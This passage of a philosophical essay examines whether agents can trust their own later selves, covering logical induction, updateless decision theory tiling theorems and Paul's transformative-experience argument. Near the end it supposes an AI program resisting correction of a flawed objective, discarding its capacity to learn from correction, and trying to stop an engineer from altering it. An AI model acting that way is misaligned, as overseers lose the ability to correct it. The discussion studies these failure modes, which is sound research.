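An agent that relies on credences can act on claims it has not proved. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, contrast a proof checker, which gives no verdict on a statement until it has a valid proof, with an estimator, which always gives a best guess. For example, one can estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2 by treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent. The water program could likewise judge it very likely that its successor's reasoning is consistent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu warn that a new observation can overturn such an estimate. The same method predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until one notices that one number in each pair is even.

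The agent must also have credences about its own credences, which could bring back the problems of self-reference. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over when "I can prove X" is replaced with "my credence in X is at least 0.9". If it did, an agent that was certain of "if my credence in X is at least 0.9, then X" would have to be certain of X. But an agent can give "0 = 1" a credence of 0 and be certain that this credence is below 0.9. It can then be certain of the conditional, because the "if" part is false, and still reject 0 = 1. A proof-based agent cannot do the same, because it cannot prove its own consistency.

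This assumes that an agent can know its own credences without contradiction. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues proved in 2013 that it very nearly can. They call their condition a reflection principle, but it concerns present credences rather than later ones. For every sentence X and all fractions a and b:

**If a < P(X) < b, then P("a < P(X) < b") = 1**

The agent can be certain of its credences to any number of decimal places, though not always of their exact values. An example is the sentence G, "my credence in G is below 0.5". If the agent's credence in G were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of this and so certain of G. If its credence were above 0.5, the agent would be certain of that and so certain that G is false. Both cases are contradictory, so its credence is exactly 0.5. The agent knows that its credence is extremely close to 0.5 but is unsure whether it is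 slightly below.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's team proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies this condition while obeying the laws of probability and giving every theorem a probability of 1. No program can compute such an assignment, so the result describes an infinitely powerful reasoner. The result guarantees self-knowledge but not good delegation, so it does not prevent the procrastination paradox.

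Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. Each day it assigns credences to mathematical statements, while a slow theorem prover settles more of them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each credence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. They require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A market of traders with limited computing power thus replaces the bookmaker.

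One consequence is a self-trust theorem. Roughly, for a suitable later day m:

**Pₙ(X | Pₘ(X) > p) is at least about p**

On day n, supposing that it will later give X a credence above p, the algorithm gives X a credence of at least about p. Any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy tickets that were underpriced given the algorithm's later beliefs, then sell them at a profit. Like total trust, the theorem requires "at least" rather than an exact match. It also slightly blurs the cut-off at p. With a sharp cut-off, a sentence such as "my credence in this sentence on day m will be below 0.5" would be a counterexample, because learning that the later credence was 0.5 or more would show that the sentence was false.

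Logical induction also gives the water program some of the assurance that it could not get from proof. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows from day to day, the algorithm's credence that its axioms yield no contradiction within that limit approaches 1. Its credence that they never yield a contradiction does not approach 1, because the axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

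The theorem suits a successor that runs the same algorithm with more time to think, and the water program's faster copy is close to that. It doesn't cover a successor that reasons in a redesigned way, and Ada's implant is even further from the case it covers. Even for the faster copy, the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the program can rely on it yet. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice.

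### Good beliefs and bad aims

In the theory of Dorst and colleagues, a person who defers combines the expert's credences with her own utilities. A successor acts on its own credences and its own utilities. Suppose Ada totally trusts her successor about the shares and wants the profits to pay for her brother's care. If her successor would rather spend them on a private observatory, its better judgement about shares will make it richer without helping her brother. Ada was right to trust its beliefs, but she should not have taken that trust as a reason to hand over her savings.

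The results about self-reference have the same limit. A logical inductor has credences about mathematics but no aims, so its self-trust theorem would hold equally well inside a program whose goal was to protect the city's water or to sell it.

The water program can avoid this problem by keeping control of the gates and using its successor only to forecast floods. Ada could do the same with a computer on her desk, but not with an implant that might change what she cares about.

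## When an expected-utility agent has no wish to change its later choices

An agent may want to alter a successor even if that successor shares its aims and has excellent beliefs. This happens when the agent's decision rule recommends one choice in advance and a different one when the time comes. An agent that notices the difference has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand.

### Counterfactual mugging

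Vladimir Nesov described such a case, called counterfactual mugging, in 2009. Omega, a being that can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether you would have paid after heads, and gives you $100 if so and nothing if not. You know this in advance.

Before the toss, the two possible policies have these values:

- Pay if asked: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = **$45**
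- Refuse if asked: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = **$0**

Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and refusing costs nothing. An "updateful" agent calculates expected utility with the credences it has after learning how the coin landed, so it refuses. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, and so does evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of each one would be.

Before the toss, an updateful agent would therefore pay up to $45 to change its response to heads. It does not object to its later beliefs, because it will have learned only how the coin landed. It objects to its later decision rule, because Omega pays based on what the agent would do, and the rule leaves this out once the coin has landed.

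Threats create a similar problem even without a perfect predictor. A country may deter an attack by promising to retaliate, but retaliating would harm the country further and come too late to prevent the attack. An updateful agent would not retaliate, and rivals who know this are less likely to be deterred.

Some philosophers reply that one calculation is for choosing the best policy and the other for choosing the best action now. In *Coherent Care*, an essay from early 2026, Demski rejects this compromise. The essay treats an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not put those decisions in conflict. Demski allows an exception, though the details are unfinished. If an agent cares only about the real world, and learns which world that is when the coin lands, its choices after heads and after tails would serve different purposes, and it could reasonably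 refuse to pay.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, in 2009. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. It therefore calculates expected utility with its prior, the credences it started with. In the original version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent responds to an observation o with the action a that has the highest value of:

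**E(u | my response to o is a)**

Here u is the agent's utility and E is the expectation under the prior. When Omega asks for $10, a UDT 1.0 agent still compares $45 with $0, so it pays. It doesn't need to bind itself before the toss.

Dai soon found that UDT 1.0 can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It remembers these rules throughout.

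If the agent has a credence of 0.8 that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. If it reasons the same way on both occasions, it earns $5 when it could have earned $10. This can happen only because the agent knows which press it is making. If the two occasions looked identical to it, a single choice would determine both presses, and under UDT 1.0 it would press green.

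Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies. Pressing green both times is worth $10, pressing red both times is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green both times.

The UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red would rewrite itself if it could. If it pressed green the first time and made itself press green the second time too, it would earn $10 instead of an expected $4. So UDT 1.0 does not tile in every situation.

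### Effective policies and fairness

Demski knew of no tiling theorem for UDT as of August 2024 (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, 2024). In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published three, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

In this model, a policy lists the agent's response to every possible observation, and observations include the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they also fix the agent's response to certain other observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but changes nothing inside the agent. For example, if the action is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is the robot pretending to do so, convincingly enough to fool any onlooker.

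The effective policy describes what an agent ends up doing. It is found by replacing each self-modifying action with its twin, writing into the policy the responses that the action would have forced, and repeating this until no self-modification is left. Suppose the water program's policy is to rewrite itself on Monday so that it opens the spillway after a flood warning, although its present code would keep the spillway closed. Its effective policy is to take the twin action on Monday and open the spillway after a warning. The model excludes endless loops of rewriting and rewrites whose result depends on their order, so that every policy has exactly one effective policy.

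The theorems also assume that the world is fair, meaning that it rewards or punishes agents for what they do and not for how they think. A fine for walking east is fair because any agent can walk in another direction, but a fine for being written in C++ rather than Python is unfair. In the model, fairness means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Every tiling theorem needs some assumption like this, because an unfair world could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Real institutions are not always fair in this sense. A regulator might license only programs written in an approved language, which would give the water program a good reason to rewrite itself.

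In a fair world, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because any such policy is worth exactly as much as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification. The agent may still be indifferent between the two, and this theorem does not rule out self-modification in that case.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its response to every observation in one enormous calculation, so none of its decisions has to rely on another. A real agent has to think afresh in new situations, and by the Vingean principle it cannot know beforehand what a smarter successor will conclude.

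UDT 1.0 is more promising because it makes each choice separately while uncertain about the others. It needs a further assumption, policy coordination, to rule out cases like the two buttons. Under this assumption, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it must also look at least as good when considered by itself. The two buttons violate this because pressing green twice is the better policy, but each green press looks worse.

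With policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy, so it rates any self-modifying action no higher than the action that has the same outward effects but leaves the agent unchanged. Demski and colleagues object that the agent's trust in itself comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. The agent never has to consider how it makes them.

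### Trust based on knowing one's own decision rule

Their main theorem replaces policy coordination with assumptions about what a UDT 1.0 agent knows about itself. Suppose the water program must decide on Monday whether to hold water back or release some, and a flood warning will arrive on Tuesday. The program assigns these expected utilities:

| Monday's action | Open the spillway on Tuesday | Keep it closed |
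|---|---|---|
| Hold water | 90 | 40 |
| Release water | 80 | 60 |

On Monday, the program could also hold water and rewrite its code so that it must open the spillway on Tuesday. The theorem uses five assumptions to prove that it has no reason to prefer this:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each rewrite fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not another rewrite.
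- **Fine-grained fairness.** A rewrite is worth exactly as much as its outward twin combined with the response it would have forced.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The "argmax" is the option with the highest value. The agent finds the best pair of responses to two observations. It then supposes only that its later response will be "whatever belongs to the best pair", without naming that response. Under this supposition, it must expect at least the value of the best pair.
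- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose whatever looks best according to UDT 1.0. It need not know what that will be.

Let m be the rewrite, m̂ its outward twin, and r the response that the rewrite forces on Tuesday. V(m) is the expected utility of the rewrite. For any Monday action a that rewrites nothing and any Tuesday response b, V(a, b) is the expected utility of doing a and then b.

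1. V(m) = V(m̂, r), by fine-grained fairness.
2. V(m̂, r) ≤ the highest V(a, r), because the twin is one of the actions available on Monday.
3. The highest V(a, r) ≤ the highest V(a, b), because r is one of the responses available on Tuesday.
4. The highest V(a, b) ≤ the highest V(a, "whatever belongs to the best pair"), by faith in joint argmax.
5. The highest V(a, "whatever belongs to the best pair") = the highest V(a, "whatever looks best by itself"), by action coordination.
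6. The highest V(a, "whatever looks best by itself") = the highest V(a), because the program already knows that it chooses in this way.

So the rewrite is worth no more than the best action that leaves the code alone. In the example, holding water and forcing the spillway open is worth 90, and holding water and leaving Tuesday's decision until Tuesday is worth at least as much. Action coordination is plausible here because opening the spillway is better whatever the program does on Monday. It fails for the two buttons, where green belongs to the best pair but red looks best by itself.

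This argument relies on the program knowing that its later choice will apply the same rule to the same prior and utility function. The program does not need to know whether it will open the spillway. Unlike a proof-based agent, it also does not need a proof that its later reasoning is sound.

### Knowing how good a choice will be before making it

Faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption, because it requires the program to value "hold water, then do whatever is best" at 90 or more even if it has not yet worked out what is best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

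The program might reasonably assign a lower value to leaving the decision until Tuesday. If it assigns only 70 because it might miscalculate in the rush that day, rewriting its code on Monday would look better by 20. People similarly write emergency plans in advance because they expect to think less clearly in an emergency.

However, the assumption allows overestimates. A program that wrongly believed its Tuesday choice would be worth 1,000 would satisfy the assumption and see no reason to rewrite anything. Overconfidence alone can therefore leave an agent with no wish to change its later choices.

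A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption by allowing for error. If the agent undervalues its later choice by some amount, rewriting itself can look better by at most that amount, because the remaining steps of the argument do not magnify the error. Errors in the other assumptions about the agent's self-knowledge add to this maximum. The manuscript then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results. Under suitable conditions, its average error shrinks towards zero, and so does the average advantage it sees in rewriting itself.

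One of those conditions restricts how the agent's choices at different observations may depend on each other. The agent can avoid this condition by committing to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It can learn what a rewrite is worth without carrying it out, by taking the ordinary action with the same outward effect and later choosing the response that the rewrite would have forced.

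For the water program, trying every combination would include repeatedly keeping the spillway closed during floods. Even if the average shrinks to zero, large errors can still occur on rare occasions, and one could be enough for a harmful rewrite. The result also requires repetition, and Ada cannot learn the value of her implant by facing the same operation a thousand times.

### Large, uncertain and permanent changes

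Replacing the water program's planner would change the program's response to almost every observation, but the main theorem covers only rewrites that change the response to a single observation. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax this restriction considerably, but they think some limits will remain, especially for agents that learn from experience.

They reason that an agent learns how good a change is by observing its consequences. A permanent change affects infinitely many later choices, and at any date the agent has seen the results of only finitely many. If the new planner has worked well for ten years, the program still has not seen how it will handle everything that comes later. The same is true of an endless chain of rewrites in which each version installs the next. The program could have good theoretical grounds for expecting the planner to work, but experience alone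 cannot fully settle whether it will.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* keeps the restriction to one response and assumes that the agent keeps using the same learning process. A successor that learned differently would have its own estimates, and the agent would need a way to compare them with its present ones. The paper leaves this question open. Ada faces a version of it, since her implant might change how she learns.

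The 2025 theorems also treat self-modification as a special class of actions whose effects are known and certain. Demski dropped this assumption in a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (September 2025), in which the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, because an ordinary decision to release water could flood the room that houses the program's computer. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski nevertheless calls the paper an incremental improvement.

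### Choosing a prior

A UDT agent avoids conflict with its later self by judging every choice from the same prior. It can still respond to evidence, because its policy can assign different actions to different observations. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows you some practice tosses.

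Suppose there are twenty practice tosses and all of them land heads. The chance that the next toss lands heads is then 21/22. If Omega considers only what you would do after seeing these twenty heads, paying is worth:

(21/22) × (−$10) + (1/22) × $100 = **−$5**

So UDT recommends refusing. In general, it recommends paying only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But Omega might instead consider everything you could have seen in the practice tosses, and pay the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. Then UDT recommends paying even after twenty heads, because being willing to do so also raises your chance of winning the $100 when the practice tosses come out differently.

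This works only if the prior is sensible. A logical inductor is an algorithm whose beliefs about mathematics improve as it computes, and its early credences can be almost anything. If an agent kept judging its choices by those credences, it would be following the commitments of an earlier self that had done almost no reasoning. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski concedes that updateless decision theory (UDT) in some senses does not learn.

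It is also unclear how much a prior should include. *Coherent Care* describes this as a real drawback of UDT and asks which mathematical truths the prior should already contain. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, rewards agents who would have paid. If the prior gives even and odd equal probability, paying is worth $45. But if the digit is even and the prior includes that fact, paying is worth −$10.

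Demski defends open-minded updatelessness, a compromise in which an agent revises some of the probabilities it uses to judge its choices but does not fully update on the evidence. Demski and colleagues also conjecture that logical induction with extra consistency conditions could support a tiling theorem for agents with limited computing power, but have not proved one.

In early 2026, Demski had still not settled on the next theorem to attempt. Perfecting decision theory is a lower priority in Demski's current research description for MATS. The new project models trust between two logical inductors that do update on evidence, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other progress in AI. The aim is to find out when the first should trust the second.

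### Stable pursuit of a bad goal

Every step of the main theorem uses the utility function the agent has when it considers the rewrite. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's later choices look good by its present standards, which may be bad.

Suppose the water program's designers defined its utility as the volume of water it delivers, and forgot about contamination. They could fill in the table for Monday and Tuesday with volumes, and the argument would still hold if the five assumptions did. The program would trust a successor that pumped contaminated water into people's homes, and would expect no gain from a correction that made it deliver less. Moser and colleagues point out that *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* also takes the evaluation of outcomes as given.

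Changes that raise expected utility can also make such a mistake harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that can modify what they are able to represent, how they learn and which later changes they accept. Such an agent may keep performing well in the short term while losing its ability to learn from correction. For example, the water program might delete its model of water quality to free computing power for predicting demand. It would deliver more water but could no longer learn that the water was making people ill. The main theorem does not cover this change, because the change affects far more than one response. The program would approve the change if it considered only the volume of water it expected to deliver.

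An agent's trust in itself does not make it willing to let others alter it. Demski and colleagues connect that willingness, known as corrigibility, with whether an AI system trusts the people who want to modify it. A program that completely trusted its own later choices might still try to stop an engineer from adding contamination to its objective.

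## Choosing a change one cannot imagine

The water program can look up how much it values an outcome because its code contains its utility function. Ada can't look up her values this way. To choose between two jobs, she would picture herself in each and see which life she preferred, and she would like to decide about the implant the same way. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this method fails for some of the most important choices people make, including whether to have a child.

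### Paul's argument

As Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, real people don't have to calculate expected utilities exactly, but they do need a rough value for each outcome. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person can choose rationally only if she can assign at least rough values to the possible outcomes.
2. If she is choosing by what her life would be like, those values depend on what it would be like for her to live each outcome.
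3. She cannot know what some outcomes would be like until she has lived them.
4. So she cannot value those outcomes beforehand, and cannot rationally choose on this basis whether to bring them about.

Paul supports the third premise with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything that science can tell her about light and the eye, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Until then, she also doesn't know how red will make her feel. It might delight or terrify her, and even if she knew it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how much. Paul concludes that Mary cannot put a value on seeing red beforehand. Seeing red is an epistemically transformative experience for her, which means that it teaches her something she could not have learned without having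 it.

A change can also be personally transformative, meaning it substantially alters a person's core preferences or point of view. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already accepted and love their new lives, but they say they can't explain them to a mere human. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. A childless person has never felt a parent's attachment to their own child, and that attachment may change what they care about.

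Someone might guess correctly how much they will enjoy being a parent, but Paul does not count a lucky guess as a rational basis for choosing. Cautious decision rules don't help. Under the "maximin" rule, for example, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but someone who can't judge how good or bad the outcomes would be can't tell which option that is.

On Paul's view, someone who decides against having children because of what they imagine parenthood would be like is no more rational than someone who decides to have them. If the argument applies to Ada, it removes her grounds for comparing the implant with her present life. She needs that comparison to refuse the implant as much as to accept it, so the argument is not a reason to refuse.

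The argument also depends on what decision theory is used for. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, points out that some theorists use it only to evaluate choices. They would call a man rational for taking an umbrella on a wet day even if he was just copying Mary Poppins, as long as taking it maximised his expected utility. Paul is concerned with people who, like Ada, want to use their utilities to reach a decision and so need to know what those utilities are.

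### Must a rational chooser know what the result is like?

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, extend the argument to enhancement. They concentrate on rationality as judged by a person's own values and preferences, and they use three premises:

1. A choice is rational only if the chooser considers sufficient substantial information.
2. By definition, nobody can get sufficient substantial information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
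3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

It follows that rationally choosing to enhance oneself is sometimes impossible in principle.

The third premise is plausible. Lyreskog and McKeown compare radical enhancement to seeing the Earth from space, which many astronauts say profoundly changed their outlook, even though earlier astronauts had told them about it. They also discuss a proposal to make people feel as much empathy for strangers as they now feel for those close to them. Few of us can imagine living like that, or imagine what Nick Bostrom describes as a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a beetle's.

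The first premise is harder to assess because "sufficient" could mean several things. Lyreskog and McKeown illustrate it with a game show. A contestant who wants as much money as possible must pick one of two closed boxes, one orange and fluffy, the other purple and shiny. These descriptions don't help her choose. If the host then tells her that purple boxes always contain the larger prize, she should pick the purple one. She still doesn't know how much money is in it, but she has sufficient information because she knows which box serves her goal better.

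If that is what "sufficient" means, the second premise is not true by definition. By definition, a person can't know beforehand what an epistemically transformative experience is like, but she could still know that people who have it are nearly always glad they did. Lyreskog and McKeown could reply that the contestant already knows she wants money, whereas an enhancement might change what a person wants. That difference is real, but it concerns which preferences should count, not whether Ada can imagine the result.

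In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) find the same gap in Paul's argument. They imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives people an experience that almost none of them has had before. Thousands of customers have tried it, and all of them valued it greatly. Mary can't know what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it. She can also learn from behaviour, just as we can tell that a dog bounding around on a beach is enjoying itself even if we don't know what it is like to be a dog.

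Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument, if sound, would apply to far more decisions than it seems to. Accepting a first date has some small chance of leading to parenthood. If a person cannot estimate the value of parenthood, they cannot estimate the value of accepting the date either, and the same would be true of almost every other decision.

The point is even clearer with bad experiences. Most people don't know exactly what being mauled by a shark is like, but *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) argues that they can rationally prefer to avoid it, and Friedman thinks Paul would agree. Perhaps a few people would feel ecstasy instead of agony. If we can ignore that possibility when deciding where to swim, it is unclear why similar possibilities should stop us from estimating at all what parenthood would be worth to us.

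Paul comes close to conceding that a person can assign values to an experience without knowing what it is like, though that knowledge was supposed to be necessary. Suppose a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what values to assign to having one yourself. Paul says you could then use decision theory, but doubts that the duplicate could teach you what having a child is like. Paul rightly dismisses the duplicate as science fiction, but real testimony differs from the duplicate's mainly in coming from people who are less like you.

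### Similar experiences and trained imagination

Some critics accept that a chooser should know what the outcome is like, but argue that people can learn enough about this beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several versions of this reply. Elizabeth Harman argues that bringing up a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, is some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy suggests that babysitting and raising a cat share elements with parenthood. Nathaniel Sharadin starts from ordinary facts, such as the sleep and money that parents usually lose. Many childless people know what it is like to be tired and poor, and Sharadin (2015) argues that the reasonable expectations they form from this are enough for a rational choice.

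Paul answers that looking after other people's children differs in kind from having one's own. Paul replies to Harman that if earlier experiences did teach her what parenthood is like, then becoming a parent was not transformative for her. This protects the claim that nobody can know a transformative experience in advance, but it makes the claim less useful, because Ada can't easily tell before the operation whether her experience has already taught her enough.

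Amy Kind treats imagination as a skill that people have to different degrees. Someone with a good imagination could imagine parenthood by starting from an evening of babysitting and gradually scaling it up. Nomy Arpaly similarly blames our poor imaginations for much of our ignorance. Most people have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they could work this out.

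Ada's best days, when she concentrates easily and understands problems at once, might give her a fair idea of life with an implant that made every day like that. They would help much less if the implant gave her a new sense or joined her mind to other people's, because she has experienced nothing similar. The imagination reply therefore works best for modest enhancements, which are also the ones she least needs it for.

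### Credences about one's own utilities

Ada can use Pettigrew's method without imagining anything. She treats her own future utilities as another uncertainty and assigns a credence to each possibility.

Suppose the surgeon has operated on many people like Ada. Of these, 70% report that life with the implant has a value of 10, and 30% report a value of −8. Ada gives her present life a value of 2 on the same scale. She replaces the single outcome "I have the implant" with two:

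- I have the implant and value my life at 10.
- I have the implant and value my life at −8.

She now knows the utility of each outcome, because the description includes it. What she doesn't know is which outcome she would get, and the patients' reports give her credences of 0.7 and 0.3:

EU(accept) = (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −8) = 7 − 2.4 = **4.6**

EU(refuse) = **2**

So she should accept, even though she has no idea what living with the implant is like.

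Paul agrees that a person can form such credences but objects that choosing this way is inauthentic. Suppose Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but she has one anyway, only because surveys show that parents are better off. Paul finds this bizarre because Anne seems to have ignored her own feelings and relied on other people's answers to decide her future. Paul (2019) adds that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother does not tell her what being a mother will be like.

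Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has simply changed her mind in response to evidence. They say a decision can be first-personal because it uses the person's own imagination or because it aims to satisfy the person's own preferences. Only the second seems necessary for authenticity, and a decision based on surveys can meet it. Pettigrew similarly argues that someone who lets society settle a moral question may have stopped asking what they themselves think is right, whereas Ada consults other patients to learn about her own utilities.

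This answers most of the objection. Ada may still want to understand the life she is choosing as well as know that she would value it, and she can't get that understanding from the statistics. But it is only one of the things she wants, and lacking it doesn't make her choice irrational.

Sarah Moss has a different worry about the statistics. About 0.7% of living people will die within a year. Pettigrew was 35 when he discussed this example, and you don't know that his own chance of dying was 0.7%, because he also belonged to another reference class, 35-year-olds, whose death rate may be very different. Moss holds that a credence can be a reason for acting only if it amounts to knowledge, and that in a high-stakes choice it amounts to knowledge only if the person can rule out the relevant alternative classes. Ada knows that 70% of patients like her are happy with the implant, but "like her"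 could mean the same age, the same job or the same temperament.

Pettigrew replies that this problem has nothing special to do with new experiences. A doctor whose treatment cured 98% of trial patients also can't be sure that the figure applies to the patient in the next room. Ada should include her uncertainty about the reference class in her credences. Suppose she is an anxious person. She thinks it equally likely that anxious patients do as well as everyone else, with 70% reporting a value of 10, and that only 40% of them do. Her credence in the good outcome is then 0.55:

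(0.55 × 10) + (0.45 × −8) = 5.5 − 3.6 = **1.9**

This is just below 2, so she should now refuse. Moss is right that the choice of reference class can reverse a decision, but Ada can take this into account without first being certain which class to use.

Another weakness of the patients' reports is that the implant has already changed the people giving them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* suggests that researchers may need to follow people over time to capture such changes. Interviews before and after the operation would show Ada how often patients' preferences changed, but she would still have to decide whether to judge the implant by the earlier or the later preferences.

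### The first patient

Now suppose nobody has had the implant. Lyreskog and McKeown note that no human has ever had an IQ of 500, so we have no data on extreme enhancements and are in the position of people before the first astronauts. Ada has no patients to observe or hear from. She can still list possible utilities and assign credences to them, but she has very little to base them on.

Ada may be able to say only that the chance of the good outcome is between 0.4 and 0.8. The expected utility of accepting is then between −0.8 and 6.4, while that of refusing is still 2. Pettigrew describes two kinds of rule for such cases, and neither requires her to refuse. A liberal rule permits any option that is best on at least one credence in the range, so she may either accept or refuse. A conservative rule permits only an option that is best on every credence in the range, so it forbids both, even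 though she must do one or the other.

She also can't be sure that she has listed all the important outcomes. Suppose she keeps the original figures but adds a 1% chance of a disaster worth −500. The expected utility of accepting falls from 4.6 to:

(0.99 × 4.6) + (0.01 × −500) = 4.55 − 5 = **−0.45**

The first patient to have the operation can't check whether such disasters happened to others, as she could if thousands of people had already had it. The first person to receive a radical enhancement may well be unable to put any reasonable limits on the values it might have for her. Paul claims the same of prospective parents and parenthood, which is hard to believe when billions of people have had children.

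The first patient's main problem is therefore a lack of evidence. Dougherty and colleagues class this with other cases of sparse or messy evidence, which are difficult for decision theory whether or not the experience is new. If the implant became common, Ada could make a much better decision, even though life with it would be just as hard for her to imagine. This is a good reason for her to let other people go first, but a weaker one if her present life is bad enough. If a progressive brain disease made staying as she is worth −20, accepting the implant would be better on every figure in this section.

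Lyreskog and McKeown suggest in a footnote that staying the same may have an advantage, because Ada knows what her present life is like and can rationally choose it for what she values in it. They allow that there may be an argument against this. A simple one is that knowing her present life is worth 2 doesn't show that it is worth more than the alternative, so to prefer it she needs some estimate of what she is giving up.

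### Choosing for the sake of discovery

*Becoming a Vampire* proposes that people decide whether to have a transformative experience according to whether they want to discover who they will become. Ada can't know what the implant would be like, but she can know how curious she is about it. In Pettigrew's reconstruction of Paul's proposal, the calculation keeps its usual form, but the utilities record only how much she values the discovery. Accepting can therefore be rational for someone who values it highly, as can refusing for someone who would prefer not to find out.

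Lyreskog and McKeown accept this as an exception to their own argument. If Ada's main aim is to explore new states of mind, not knowing what they are like is no obstacle. But they observe that advocates of enhancement rarely give this reason, and usually promise longer lives, better thinking or better behaviour instead. Curiosity is not evidence that an enhancement will deliver any of these.

*Choosing to be changed* objects that Paul's proposal neglects practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles that a person endorses. In the paper's main example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her. But she values being a doctor and wants to help people in need, which gives her a good reason to go whether or not she is curious about the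 experience. Paul allows people to act on such reasons, so the disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give discovery.

One difficulty is that the experience might change Julia's identity too. *Choosing to be changed* answers that she can still act with integrity by doing what her present values require. This works for Julia, because her patients benefit from her going even if she later becomes disillusioned. It works less well for Ada. Suppose she accepts the implant so that she can do better medical research, and it then leaves her indifferent to medicine. She would have acted on her values, but the research would not get done.

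The other objection is moral. If a woman told you she had decided to have a child only to find out what it was like, you would probably not be satisfied. You would expect her to mention the child. The same is true of marriage. Paul also discusses parents who must decide whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives a sense of hearing. The parents' curiosity seems irrelevant, since the child will live with the result. Ada's choice also affects other people. If her brother depends on her for his care, he could fairly ask for a better reason than curiosity.

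*Choosing to be changed* still lets discovery serve as a tie-breaker when a person's other reasons are evenly balanced. This limited role seems about right, because discovery is a poor guide to how good a result will be. Being mauled by a shark would also teach Ada something new, and a disastrous implant might be as revealing as a successful one. Before she lets curiosity decide, she needs some reason to think the other benefits and drawbacks are roughly equal, so she has to go back to estimating them.

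### Imagination and the Vingean principle

Paul's argument and the Vingean principle both imply that an agent cannot foresee its successor in detail, but for different reasons. Deep Blue's programmers could have worked out its moves with enough time and paper, but more time would not help Mary, who already knows all the science and lacks only the experience itself.

An agent can therefore face one limit without the other. The water program can't predict a smarter planner's decisions, even if that planner has no conscious experience. A person in the early stages of dementia may be unable to imagine life in the late stages, although her later self will not be smarter than she is now.

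The two ideas also set different requirements for an agent that lacks detailed foresight. Under the Vingean principle, general knowledge can be enough, as it was for Deep Blue's programmers. Paul requires more, at least of someone who wants to choose both rationally and authentically based on what her life will be like. The Mystery Closet suggests that this requirement is too strict. Mary has a good enough reason to go in even though she knows only that people value what is inside.

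Ada might learn that nearly all patients like her value their new lives highly, but that may not be enough for her to decide, because the implant may have changed the standards by which they judge. Even if she could vividly picture herself enjoying life with the implant, she would still have to decide how much that enjoyment should count if it depended on tastes she does not yet have.

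## Which self's values should decide

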